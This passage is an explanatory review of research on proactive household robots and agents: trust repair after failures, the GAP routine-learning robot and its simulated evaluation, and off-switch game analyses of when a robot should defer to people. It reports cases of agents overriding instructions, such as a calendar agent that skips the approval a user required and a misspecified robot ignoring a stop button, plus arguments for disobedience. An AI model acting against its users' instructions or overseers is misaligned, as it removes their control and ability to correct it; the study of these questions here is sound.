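These models treat every failure as bad performance. But a robot that drops the eggs has made an error of skill, while one that carefully brings eggs to someone making a cheese sandwich has misjudged what the person wanted. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) draws a similar distinction between performance failures and moral failures, and cites research on people which suggests that trust needs a different kind of repair after each. Bringing unwanted eggs is hardly a moral failure, but the cook may feel that the robot is ignoring her.

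### After an error of skill

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 students work with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks for a wall and, in another task, counted the bricks in storage. In each task the robot succeeded once and then failed on purpose. After the failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

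| | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

After the robot apologized, people regained 44 percent of the lost trust in the first task and 38 percent in the second. But everyone received the apology, so some of that trust might have returned without it. Ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication recovered most, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. That seems reasonable, since an apology is no evidence that the robot will count correctly next time.

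A robot can apologise only if it notices the failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested this with 54 people who took turns with a robot to complete six puzzles. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it. Afterwards it did nothing, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary, or explained the mistake, apologised and corrected any misplaced or dropped piece.

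Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 before any failure and 5.69 after the first. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged the problem. A vague admission worked about as well as a full explanation and repair, although some people disliked having to do the robot's work. When the robot stayed silent, one participant felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". When the robot froze, admitting the failure brought no benefit, perhaps because many people had taken the pause for thinking time.

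Tabatabaei and colleagues also suggest that a severe failure hurts trust more when it follows a mild one. This is still a guess, because their test of whether a failure's effect on trust depended on the severity of the previous failure was not significant (p = 0.19). Three different kinds of failure also didn't lower trust significantly more than one kind repeated.

All these failures were errors of skill, because there was no doubt about which puzzle the person and the robot were solving. An error about what someone wanted is harder for a robot to detect. A camera can show that the gripper is empty, but it can't show whether someone wanted the eggs that are on the counter.

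Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared four messages after an error of skill. In an online simulation of a hospital, people made 60 deliveries of medicine, and each time chose between sending a robot and steering it themselves. The robot failed a quarter of the time when it worked alone. From the choices of 16 people, the researchers estimated how each message changed the probability of high or low trust:

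| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

A successful delivery did more to restore trust than any message, turning low trust into high with a probability of 0.21. The ranking of the messages is uncertain because the robot would have failed only about 240 times, or roughly 60 times per message, even if everyone had sent it every time.

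Judged by points alone, people with high trust in this experiment trusted the robot too much, which bears on the objection about unearned trust. Participants earned 50 points when the robot succeeded, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. The robot succeeded 75 percent of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average. It would have needed to succeed more than 87 percent of the time (130/150) to beat steering. Yet people with high trust sent it on every simple delivery and 91 percent of the complex ones, although the score left out the effort of steering. Denial was the message that best maintained this excess trust, but Mangalindan and colleagues advise against it when the robot really is at fault.

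In both 2025 experiments, the robot acted after a person had requested a delivery or chosen to send it. The experiments show how people respond to bad work, but people may be less forgiving if they never asked for the work.

### The right result without permission

In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), one participant didn't want a robotic environment to anticipate their wishes, asking "what if it predicts something wrong?" *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of error in software agents, which have no body and do jobs such as booking appointments. Thirty students and professionals read logs of an agent's work over a simulated week, imagined being its user, and rated their trust in it on three of the days.

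In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent to get her approval before it adds anything to her calendar. On the second day, it proposes a review session and waits for her answer. On the fourth day, it adds one without asking. The session is useful, since it fits a free slot and covers the right material, but the agent has ignored her instruction to ask first.

Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, and rose by 1.27 when it went back to respecting them. In logs where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the final action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. One participant wrote that there was "no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

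These users had stated their wishes in advance. A robot that fetches eggs because it guessed wrong has not disobeyed anyone, so it may lose less trust. The participants also only read about the agents and did not experience the consequences of a mistake.

Asking too much also lowered trust when the user had told the agent to act alone, but people minded it less than action without permission. Oh and colleagues had people choose between an agent that followed the user's wishes about asking but left out some details, and one that ignored those wishes but did the work perfectly. When the user wanted to approve each action, people chose the agent that asked, despite its less complete work, 68 percent of the time. When the user had told the agent to act alone, people chose the one that did so only 15 percent of the time. In the other cases, they accepted an unnecessary question in exchange for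 better work.

The timing of help also mattered. Participants would accept correct help in only 27 percent of cases when it competed with the user's current work, such as by using computing power she needed. They would accept it in 98 percent of cases when the agent worked while she slept, even if she had to correct the result in the morning. When immediate help would take only ten minutes to review and would not threaten her deadline, 64 percent still preferred overnight help. A robot could similarly clean the kitchen overnight, but it can't postpone tasks like fetching the eggs, which the cook needs while busy.

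## A household robot that is given no goal at all

A robot that cleans the kitchen overnight without an instruction has to work out that the kitchen needs cleaning. Most of the robots described so far started with more information. The tray-setting robot knew what the finished tray should look like, and CLIPS and Mary picked from a list of possible goals. In *Robots That Take Initiative* (September 2026), Maithili Patel and Sonia Chernova of the Georgia Institute of Technology describe the problem for a home robot that has neither a goal nor a list, and test several ways of building such a robot.

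They sort robots into three levels by whether the robot knows the person's goal and whether it knows her *policy*, meaning how she chooses her next action when she has that goal.

| Level | Knows her goal? | Knows her policy? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, reactive | Yes | Yes | A factory robot beside a worker whose steps never vary |
| 1, collaborative | Yes | No | The tray-setting robot, which didn't know what she would pick up next |
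| 2, unprompted | No | No | A home robot that sets out breakfast |

"Reactive" has an unusual meaning here. A robot at level 0 could start before any command, because it knows exactly what is coming.

Patel and Chernova also assign level 2 to robots that infer a goal from a list, but point out two weaknesses. Somebody has to supply the list, and the robot can help only with something the person has already begun. If she drinks coffee every morning at eight, for example, the robot can't use that habit to make it before she starts making it herself.

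### The net value of a robot

A robot with no assigned task can't be judged by whether it finished the task. Patel and Chernova compare the day the person had with the day she would have had if the robot hadn't been there:

net value = change in the value of the goals achieved − change in total effort

The value of a goal depends on the circumstances. For example, a meal is worth more to someone who is hungry. Total effort includes the robot's wear and electricity, which researchers usually set to zero. A robot can raise the net value by saving a person effort on something she would have done anyway, doing something she would have left undone, or freeing time that she spends on another goal.

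Suppose a robot moves ten things in a morning and seven of the moves are right. Each right move saves the person one trip across the kitchen. Each wrong move takes her as much effort as three trips, because she has to notice that something is missing, search for it and carry it back. Her goals are the same as before, so the change in value is 0. The change in effort is −7 + 9, or 2, so the net value is −2. This means the robot made more work for her overall, even though most of its moves were right.

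Here the robot has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to have a positive net value, though this break-even point depends on the numbers, as it did for the smoothie robot's early grasp. If putting things back took only one trip, the same robot would have a net value of 4. If it had also watered plants that she would have let die, and she thought living plants were worth five trips, even the clumsier robot would have a net value of 3.

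Errors of this kind do more harm than missed opportunities. Bartoli, Doğan and Leite (2024) note in *STREAK* that people would rather the robot left an object alone than put it in the wrong place, because they have to retrieve a misplaced object from somewhere unknown. If the robot only fails to fetch a bowl, the person can still find it in the cupboard.

### Learning a routine from moved objects

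Patel and Chernova divide the work of an unprompted robot into grounding, anticipation and planning, and they name their method GAP after these three parts. GAP learns from a log of which object moved, when, from where and to where. On one day in the log, a bowl goes from the cupboard to the table at 8:10, then the TV remote goes back to its stand, and oatmeal and milk follow the bowl to the table at 8:20.

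*Grounding* turns this log into goals. A language model, GPT-4o mini, divides each day into episodes and names them, reusing earlier names where they fit. It can merge two names that mean the same thing, change "cereal for breakfast" to "cereal or oatmeal breakfast" after an oatmeal day, or leave out a stray action such as putting the remote away. A goal like "pick up an apple" is too narrow to help the robot predict much, while one that covers every meal is too broad to distinguish breakfast from dinner.

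*Anticipation* means estimating what she is doing now, how she usually does it and what she will do next. For each goal, GAP counts how often one move follows another, much as Symon did in the cart factory, but adds 0.5 to each count instead of 1.

GAP keeps 1,000 guesses to track her current goals. Each guess is a set of up to three goals she might have under way, with the last step she completed in each. When she moves something, a guess gains weight if the move continues one of its goals or plausibly starts a new one. Otherwise, it loses weight. GAP regularly replaces low-weight guesses with copies of higher-weight ones. If she undoes something the robot did, the guesses that had counted that step as finished also lose weight.

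A separate neural network predicts which goal she will take up next and when. This lets GAP prepare for a dinner she hasn't started.

*Planning* means choosing what to move. GAP considers any move it gives a probability above 0.1, the threshold that saved the most work in simulation. This threshold is very low, but GAP then scores each move on three other things: whether earlier steps with the same object are complete, whether it is too early for the move, and how often she has accepted that object in that place. After she rejects a placement, GAP is less likely to repeat it that day.

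GAP also adjusts how early it acts, starting with a limit of 30 minutes before the expected time. Each success lengthens the limit for that move by 1.7 minutes and each rejection shortens it by 3.3, so the limit settles where she rejects about one placement in three. At that rate, the robot helps overall only if the harm from a rejected placement is less than twice the benefit of an accepted one. In the example above, the harm was three times the benefit, so the robot would do more harm than good.

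Other researchers are building robots that remember one person's habits. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a robot that records the phases of an activity, the transitions between them and the help that suits each phase. The robot updates this memory over five days, because two kitchens that look alike may call for different help.

### A simulated person who answers back

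Patel and Chernova tested GAP in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with three households from HOMER+, a dataset of computer-generated daily routines. To build the original dataset, Patel and Chernova (2022), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, asked 21 online workers at what hours they would do various activities and had 23 people script the steps of each one. They then generated days at random from these habits. Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, made the days less regular by adding variations, such as oatmeal instead of cereal.

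The 2026 experiment used two kinds of simulated person. One, the scripted person, follows the generated day. She skips a move if the robot has already made it, and if an object isn't where she expects, she fetches it from wherever the robot left it. She never puts anything back just because the robot shouldn't have moved it.

GPT-4o mini simulates the other person, using the day's history and her planned moves for the next two hours. When the robot does something outside her plan, the model chooses whether she leaves the object there, puts it back, or takes it straight to where she will need it. It is instructed to minimize her effort. For example, she leaves a mug by the coffee maker but puts raw steak back in the fridge.

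The study compared GAP with three other methods. SLaTe-PRO, from the 2023 paper, uses a neural network to predict how the arrangement of objects will change. STREAK, by Bartoli and colleagues, makes similar predictions and is designed to learn the routines of new households without forgetting earlier ones. In the third method, GPT-4o mini read up to 14 days of the log and named the objects to move. An "oracle" that knew every future move and acted ten minutes ahead gave an upper limit. The robots only watched for the first five days, then retrained every five days.

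*Net moves saved* is the number of moves the robot spared the person minus the number she made to undo its mistakes. *Perturbed moves* are those she still had to make, but starting from where the robot had left the object. Both are given as percentages of the moves she would have made alone.

| | Net saved, language-model person | Perturbed | Net saved, scripted person | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
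| GAP | 17.7 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 10.1 |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| STREAK | −159.9 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 48.3 |
| Language model alone | −174.5 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| Oracle | 44.4 | 8.2 | 51.3 | 8.8 |

The sample days in the paper have about 65 moves each. On such a day, GAP would spare the language-model person about 12 moves, and she would find an object somewhere unexpected about eight times. With STREAK she would make about 100 extra moves, even though Patel and Chernova had limited it to two actions every ten minutes to keep it from acting far too often.

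SLaTe-PRO saved a little work on average, but its results varied so much between the three households that it must have added work in at least one of them. GAP's results varied little between them.

Patel and Chernova don't estimate the extra effort a perturbed move causes, since it depends on the person and the task. Dividing the net saving by the number of perturbed moves gives the extra effort per perturbed move that would cancel the gain, measured in ordinary moves. With the language-model person, this limit is 1.5 for GAP and about 0.1 for SLaTe-PRO. With the scripted person, it is 3.0 for GAP, 1.4 for SLaTe-PRO and 0.4 for STREAK. GAP is clearly the best of these methods, but if searching for a bowl takes as much effort as two ordinary moves, even GAP would leave the language-model person worse off.

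### Why recorded days give higher scores

Researchers had earlier tested SLaTe-PRO and STREAK by replaying recorded days and comparing each system's predictions with what the person did next. The usual measure, the F1 score, combines the share of the robot's moves that were right with the share of the person's moves that it predicted. A perfect score is 1.

| | Recorded days | Language-model person | Scripted person |
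|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | 0.296 |

Part of this fall comes from the scoring. A perfect predictor would score 1 on recorded days, but the oracle scored only 0.617 with the language-model person and 0.651 with the scripted one, because even a robot with perfect foresight can't get ahead of several moves made within the same ten minutes. SLaTe-PRO reached only 35 percent of the oracle's score with one person and 41 percent with the other, so the scoring doesn't explain most of the fall.

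When a robot predicts from a recorded day, a mistake lowers its score but doesn't change what happens next. If it wrongly predicts that the milk will go to the sofa, the milk is still in the fridge at the next step. In a home, the robot acts on that prediction and puts the milk on the sofa. It then has to predict from an arrangement it never saw while learning, so it is more likely to make another mistake. The person also starts doing new things, such as carrying milk back from the sofa, and the robot later trains on those days too.

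Patel and Chernova give a mathematical version of this spiral, in which every error permanently raises the chance of another. Suppose a robot starts with an error rate of 10 percent and each error adds one percentage point. After 90 errors, it is wrong at every step. Those 90 errors take about 235 steps on average, compared with 900 if the error rate stayed at 10 percent. Their theorem gives a cautious upper limit because it does not account for the rising error rate. In this example, the limit is a probability of at least 95 percent that the robot will be wrong at every step from about step 1,350 onward.

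The conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the damage is permanent. A person who puts the milk back also restores an arrangement the robot recognizes, and retraining could teach the robot to avoid the mistake. The simulation is better evidence that errors build up than the theorem, which shows how they could.

To measure the harm from training on disturbed days, the researchers let the robots watch without acting until the last five days. With the scripted person, SLaTe-PRO's net saving rose from 16.6 to 24.2 percent and GAP's from 30.8 to 36.1. STREAK's fell from 20.3 to 0.4 percent, probably because its continual learning method handles change better if it has already trained on it. Leaving rejected robot actions out of the training data cut the net saving by 14.3 percentage points and raised perturbed moves by 19.1, perhaps because the robot then trained on days unlike the ones it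 would face.

GAP avoids some of the spiral because it reasons about goals as well as objects. If the robot puts the bowl on the counter and she decides to eat there, she is still having breakfast, so GAP's other breakfast predictions still hold. It also learns from her rejections. With the language-model person, 62 percent of its actions were right when it helped with a goal she had already started, compared with 53 percent when it prepared for later goals.

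How badly the earlier methods failed depends on how the simulated person reacts. All of them saved moves with the scripted person, who never undoes anything. STREAK and the unaided language model had large net losses only with the person who puts things back, and a more tolerant person might have left many of those objects where the robot put them. GAP had the largest net saving with both simulated people, so its lead is more convincing than the exact size of the other methods' losses.

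Recorded days can also mislead a robot because its help may change what a person chooses to do, which the experiment hardly tests. A busy person may always make scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she may use the time to make a vegetable omelette instead. A robot built to serve her recorded breakfasts won't bring the vegetables. Patel and Chernova prove that the best robot for the recorded goals can never do better than the best robot that allows for such changes, and does worse whenever her new goals need different help. Their simulated people kept their old goals, apart from sometimes acting on one early, so the experiment measures saved effort but not anything new that the robot makes possible.

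### Habits that a robot can't predict

Some behaviour is too irregular for any robot to anticipate by watching. In the 2023 tests on recorded days, SLaTe-PRO scored 0.97 at predicting when one person would use her toothpaste, which she did at almost the same time every day. It scored 0.43 for activities whose starting times varied by more than an hour, and 0.49 when it could ask a question before each prediction.

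Patel and colleagues also demonstrated SLaTe-PRO on a real robot. The robot had learned that the person usually had an apple and coffee for breakfast, so it gave the wrong help on a morning when she wanted cereal. When it could ask which she wanted, it helped correctly with both breakfasts. GAP cannot ask, but He and colleagues showed in simulation that a robot can learn over several days when a question is worthwhile.

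### Work the person wants to keep

The simulated people can't lose trust in the robot. A language model playing a person may put away a hundred objects in a day, but it never gets angry, starts watching the robot or switches it off. Patel and Chernova recognise that supervising an untrusted robot takes effort, but their scores don't include that effort. They also say that studies with real users should check whether a language model is a good substitute for a person. People might tolerate eight misplaced objects a day in the first week but not in the fourth, or the reverse, and the simulation can't show which.

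The score also assigns nearly every move the same effort, although the general definition allows an action someone enjoys to count as little or even negative effort. If the robot makes a move that the person had planned, the simulation records a reduction in effort without asking the language model whether she minded, so she can't say that she wanted to make the omelette herself.

If six of the moves GAP spares her on a 65-move day are ones she would have enjoyed as much as she dislikes the others, each of those six counts as −1 instead of 1. The net saving of about 12 moves then disappears.

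People differ in which household tasks they would let a robot do. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five people aged 65 to 85 about 74 to 85 household tasks each. Their agreement averaged 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One would let a robot mix cake batter because it could follow a recipe, while another said, "I'd rather do it myself."

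The 2024 paper treats doing a forbidden task as the worst kind of error. After 40 examples of a person's preferences, its system was right 71 percent of the time about whether to act now, act later, remind her or do nothing. In 9 percent of cases, it did something she had ruled out. GAP could use a filter like this, but she would have to state some preferences, because a log of moved objects records that she made the omelette but not whether she liked making it.

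People may also dislike losing control even when they don't enjoy the task. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people how much control they would feel they had over four kinds of household robot. On a five-point scale, the estimated rating for a robot the user steers was about 1.9 points higher than for a fully autonomous robot programmed by the manufacturer. The gap was only about 0.9 points when the robot acted by itself but had learned the task from the user's demonstrations. People had a stronger preference for robots that left them in control when a mistake could be dangerous, as in making a snack for a child with allergies.

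These participants only watched a video and read descriptions, and all were under 35. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), participants often wanted a robotic furnishing system to ask before it moved. They welcomed unrequested help when their hands were full or the task was routine, such as taking medication. Otherwise, they preferred to ask for help.

GAP falls between two of the robots in Yang and colleagues' survey. It learns from what people do, but they never set out to teach it and may not know what it has learned. GAP might preserve much of people's feeling of control if that feeling comes from the robot doing things their way. But if it comes from choosing what to teach the robot, one that learns by watching them could feel much more like the manufacturer's robot.

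## The off-switch game and the value of waiting for an order

GAP, the household robot that learns routines from moved objects, finds out whether a person minded an action only after taking it. It could instead announce the action and give her a chance to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) calculated what that chance is worth to a robot whose only aim is to do what is good for her. They were studying whether an advanced AI system would let people switch it off, but the calculation applies equally to a household robot.

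The robot has one action in mind. The action's value to the person, U, may be positive or negative. She knows U, while the robot only has a probability for each value it might take. The robot has three options:

- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and let her decide, which is worth U if she allows it and 0 if she switches the robot off

If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Letting her decide is therefore worth the larger of U and 0, which averages E[max(U, 0)]. This average is at least as high as both E[U], the value of acting, and 0, the value of stopping. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, letting her decide is strictly better than both.

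Suppose an action has a 90 percent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 10 percent chance of being worth −40:

| | If the action is good | If it is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a rational person decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Let someone decide who is right 90% of the time | 9 | −4 | 7.7 |

Waiting has no advantage when the robot is certain. If it knows that U is 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and any chance that the human stops it by mistake makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a robot accepts correction because it is unsure what people want. In their simulations, though, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

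### A cost for waiting

The original game has no penalty for waiting, but a cook who has to wait for eggs loses time. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine an assistant that asks whether to shut off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would probably do nothing unwanted, but it would need so much attention as to be practically useless. They argue that when answers take time and effort, the best robot will sometimes act without asking.

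A simple extension, which is not in the 2016 paper, shows when. Let c be the cost of the delay, including the bother of answering. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)] − c. Without c, waiting beats acting by E[max(−U, 0)], which is the expected harm the person would have prevented. If acting is better than doing nothing, the robot should therefore act at once when

c > E[max(−U, 0)]

In the example, the expected harm is 10 percent of 40, so the robot should act only if the loss from waiting is more than 4. The benefit of 10 doesn't affect this limit, because a rational person will allow a good action and still get the benefit later.

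If waiting for an order does harm c and a wrong action does harm L, the robot should act without waiting when the probability that the action is right exceeds 1 − c/L. Symon's threshold in the cart factory, 1 − h/132, has the same form, with h, the wait for the player's next move, in place of c.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated play, in which an agent learns when to ask and a human learns when to check.

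### When she might answer wrongly

Now suppose the person judges correctly only 90 percent of the time. She refuses a good action one time in ten and lets a harmful one through one time in ten. Letting her decide is worth 7.7 instead of 9, so the robot should act at once if waiting costs more than 2.7. In general, if q is the probability that she judges correctly, the limit is

q × expected harm − (1 − q) × expected benefit

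which here is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 9. If she is right less than about 69 percent of the time, the limit is negative and the robot shouldn't wait even if waiting is free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) derived the value of waiting for any set of beliefs, allowing the human's accuracy to differ between good and harmful actions. The distinction matters in this example because 0.9 of the 1.3 points lost to her mistakes come from help she refused, and only 0.4 from harm she let through.

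Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Under their formula, someone who refuses the good action one time in ten would allow the harmful one about once in 6,600 times, which raises the limit to 3.1. This could describe a cook who can see what might go wrong, but if she can't see a harm coming, its size won't make it easier for her to stop.

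### Overruling an order

People can give a robot the wrong order, just as they can wrongly stop it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step and may follow it or do something else. The person tends to order what is best for her but sometimes makes a mistake. The robot uses all her orders so far to estimate what she prefers. Milli and colleagues define the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as how much more value it gains, on average, than a robot that follows every order.

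A person likes milk in her coffee but absent-mindedly asks for it black one morning in five. A robot that always obeys gets her coffee right 80 percent of the time. A second robot knows how often she slips but starts with no idea which coffee she prefers, so it follows her first order. After eight orders for milk and two for black, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that she prefers milk. From then on the robot brings milk every day, which is always right but means ignoring one order in five.

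Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that acts on the average of its beliefs about a person's preferences does at least as well on average as an obedient one, provided its model is correct. The two behave identically only if she never makes a mistake. As the robot learns, it approaches the best possible result, and in the end it follows her orders only when they are the best for her. A more error-prone person eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants.

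They also examined a simpler robot that picks the preferences under which her past orders are most probable, without any prior assumptions. It follows her first order as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best. No other robot that infers preferences from her orders is more obedient at the start. Misjudging how often she makes mistakes doesn't change this robot's actions, although it can change those of the theoretically optimal robot.

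### When the model leaves something out

The same ten coffee orders could also come from a person who never slips, but wants black coffee on the two mornings when she has had yoghurt. A robot that ignores breakfast still calculates odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of milk. It brings milk on the yoghurt mornings too, so it is right 80 percent of the time, while the obedient robot is always right. The robot is equally confident under both explanations, so its confidence can't show which one is true.

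Milli and colleagues found this reversal in simulations with ten actions and ten features that determined how good each action was. Robots whose models had too few features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than the robot that followed every order. A designer who is unsure what matters to someone should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

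The researchers also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. But the test would fail with the coffee because each order makes sense by itself; someone who asks for black coffee might simply like it black.

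*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes another failure. A robot can't tell a better action from a worse one, so it records both as the same action. It passes the test because it predicts the person's orders perfectly, but then it performs the worse action every time.

Carey's main example is a programming error. There is a 10 percent chance that the robot's formula for the person's preferences has a plus sign where there should be a minus. In half of those cases the robot does something that loses 50 points whatever she orders, and it ignores a stop button if one is added. This reduces the average by 2.5 points, when the best possible result is only 2. The robot is uncertain about her preferences but treats the formula as certain, so her order to stop doesn't lead it to reconsider the formula. A robot hard-wired to obey the stop button could average 0.9 points with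 the right orders, but not if it could gain points by avoiding the place where the button worked.

Overconfidence also makes a robot wait too little. If the probability of harm in the earlier example is 10 percent but the robot estimates 2 percent, it will wait only if waiting reduces the gain by less than 0.8, when the correct limit is 4. If waiting reduces the gain by 2, the robot acts at once and gains 5 on average, although letting a rational person decide would have gained 7.

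Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved that if communication reduces utility at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 imperfect comparisons. Versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, but a version that kept only its best estimate, as they say standard neural networks do, never did. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

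Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but "err on the side of obedience" for now. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, puts more weight on the harm that rigid obedience can do, and argues that AI teammates must be able to disobey counterproductive or unsafe instructions.

### When the robot has seen something she hasn't

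The off-switch game assumes that the person knows how good the action is. A robot in the next room may know something she doesn't, and then letting her decide isn't always best, even if she is rational and waiting is free. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an assistant that has code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

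| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, she should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since a mistake with old code does little harm. Asking would help more if the assistant could also tell her which code it had, because she could then make every decision correctly and the average would be 2.

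Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example in which a robot's asking for approval can warn the operator. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing and the stack will fall, an outcome worth −840 to the operator. A safe grab would be worth 430. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the risk at 30 percent, so she expects to gain 49 and would approve. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot predicts she would say yes, so it grabs the item without asking and the stack falls.

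The result changes if they share a rule that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, because she then stops it as soon as it asks. Asking is worthwhile if the robot estimates at least about a 12 percent chance that she would want to stop a dangerous grab. But if the robot asks about everything, its requests no longer warn her, and someone who has approved thirty harmless requests for eggs may approve the next one without looking up.

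### Silence and refusal

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action before it waits. A reactive robot in a kitchen may stand there until it hears a command, and the cook may not know that it could help. If she asks for only two thirds of what she wants, the value of waiting in silence in the earlier example falls from 9 to 6. Acting at once is worth 5, so the robot should act if the delay reduces that 6 by more than 1. San Martin and colleagues' puzzle experiment showed that people do keep quiet when they need something.

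A missing command is also much weaker evidence than a refusal that a person doesn't want an action. Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure that the cook wants the action, and that if she does, there is a 50 percent chance she would have asked for it by now. Her silence lowers the probability that she wants it only to 82 percent, and acting is still worth 0.9 on average. If instead she says no, and her answers are right 90 percent of the time, the probability falls to 50 percent and acting is worth −15. If her answers are always right, the probability falls to zero.

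Silence should make the robot more willing to ask, though. With the probability at 0.82, the expected harm from acting has risen from 4 to 7.3, so asking a rational person is better than acting unless asking does more harm than that. If the robot acts without asking, it may learn nothing about what she wants from her silence, because in Tong's model she can't stop such an action.

A refusal can also mean different things. Freedman and Gleave point out that if the only answers are "go ahead" and "shut off", a robot with many more rounds left may ignore "shut off" and try another proposal. They add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposed action but lets the robot suggest something else. A cook who doesn't want eggs can then say so without shutting the robot off.

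Refusals may matter apart from what they reveal about the outcome. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences can't treat ignoring a request as equivalent to complying with it, even if everything that follows is the same. The agent can be indifferent when nobody has made a request. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also separates a command to shut down from the person's preferences over actions, treating the command as an additional message.

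The calendar agent in Oh and colleagues' study shows why this distinction is useful. The agent ignored an instruction to ask first when it added a review session, but judging it only by the session's value would find no fault. Similarly, a robot that brings eggs to a cook who has said nothing is guessing what she wants, but it is overruling her if she has just said no.

### Deciding for its own sake

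In the off-switch game, a good action is worth the same whether the robot takes it alone or the person approves it first. Garber and colleagues keep this assumption and note that it lets the person give feedback without losing anything. It also means that she gains nothing from making the decision herself, which some people clearly value. In Schulz and colleagues' balancing task, for example, some people chose control over speed.

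The delay calculation can include this preference. Let d be the value the person places on making the choice, whatever she chooses. Letting a rational person decide is then worth 9 + d − c, and the robot should act at once only if c is greater than 4 + d. If d is 3, c has to be greater than 7.

With d included, even a robot that knows exactly what she wants should wait whenever the loss from the delay is less than d, so better predictions don't remove the reason to let her decide. Without d, such a robot would have no reason to wait.

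For some decisions d is negative. People in Gombolay and colleagues' mock factory, for example, were happy to let the robot assign the jobs. d is also different from wanting to do the work. A cook may be glad to have the robot fetch the eggs but want to give the order herself. Another may want to fetch them herself, which lowers the U of the robot's action, and the action is no more welcome if the robot politely asks permission.

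A robot can't easily learn d by watching, but the cook can state it, for instance by telling the robot to always ask before cooking anything. A designer can also set d for her. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference a separate value and ranks the agent's values strictly, so that no gain on the task can outweigh deference. This ranking is sensible for an order to stop, but a kitchen robot that applied it to every unrequested action would never fetch an egg early, no matter how long the cook had to wait.

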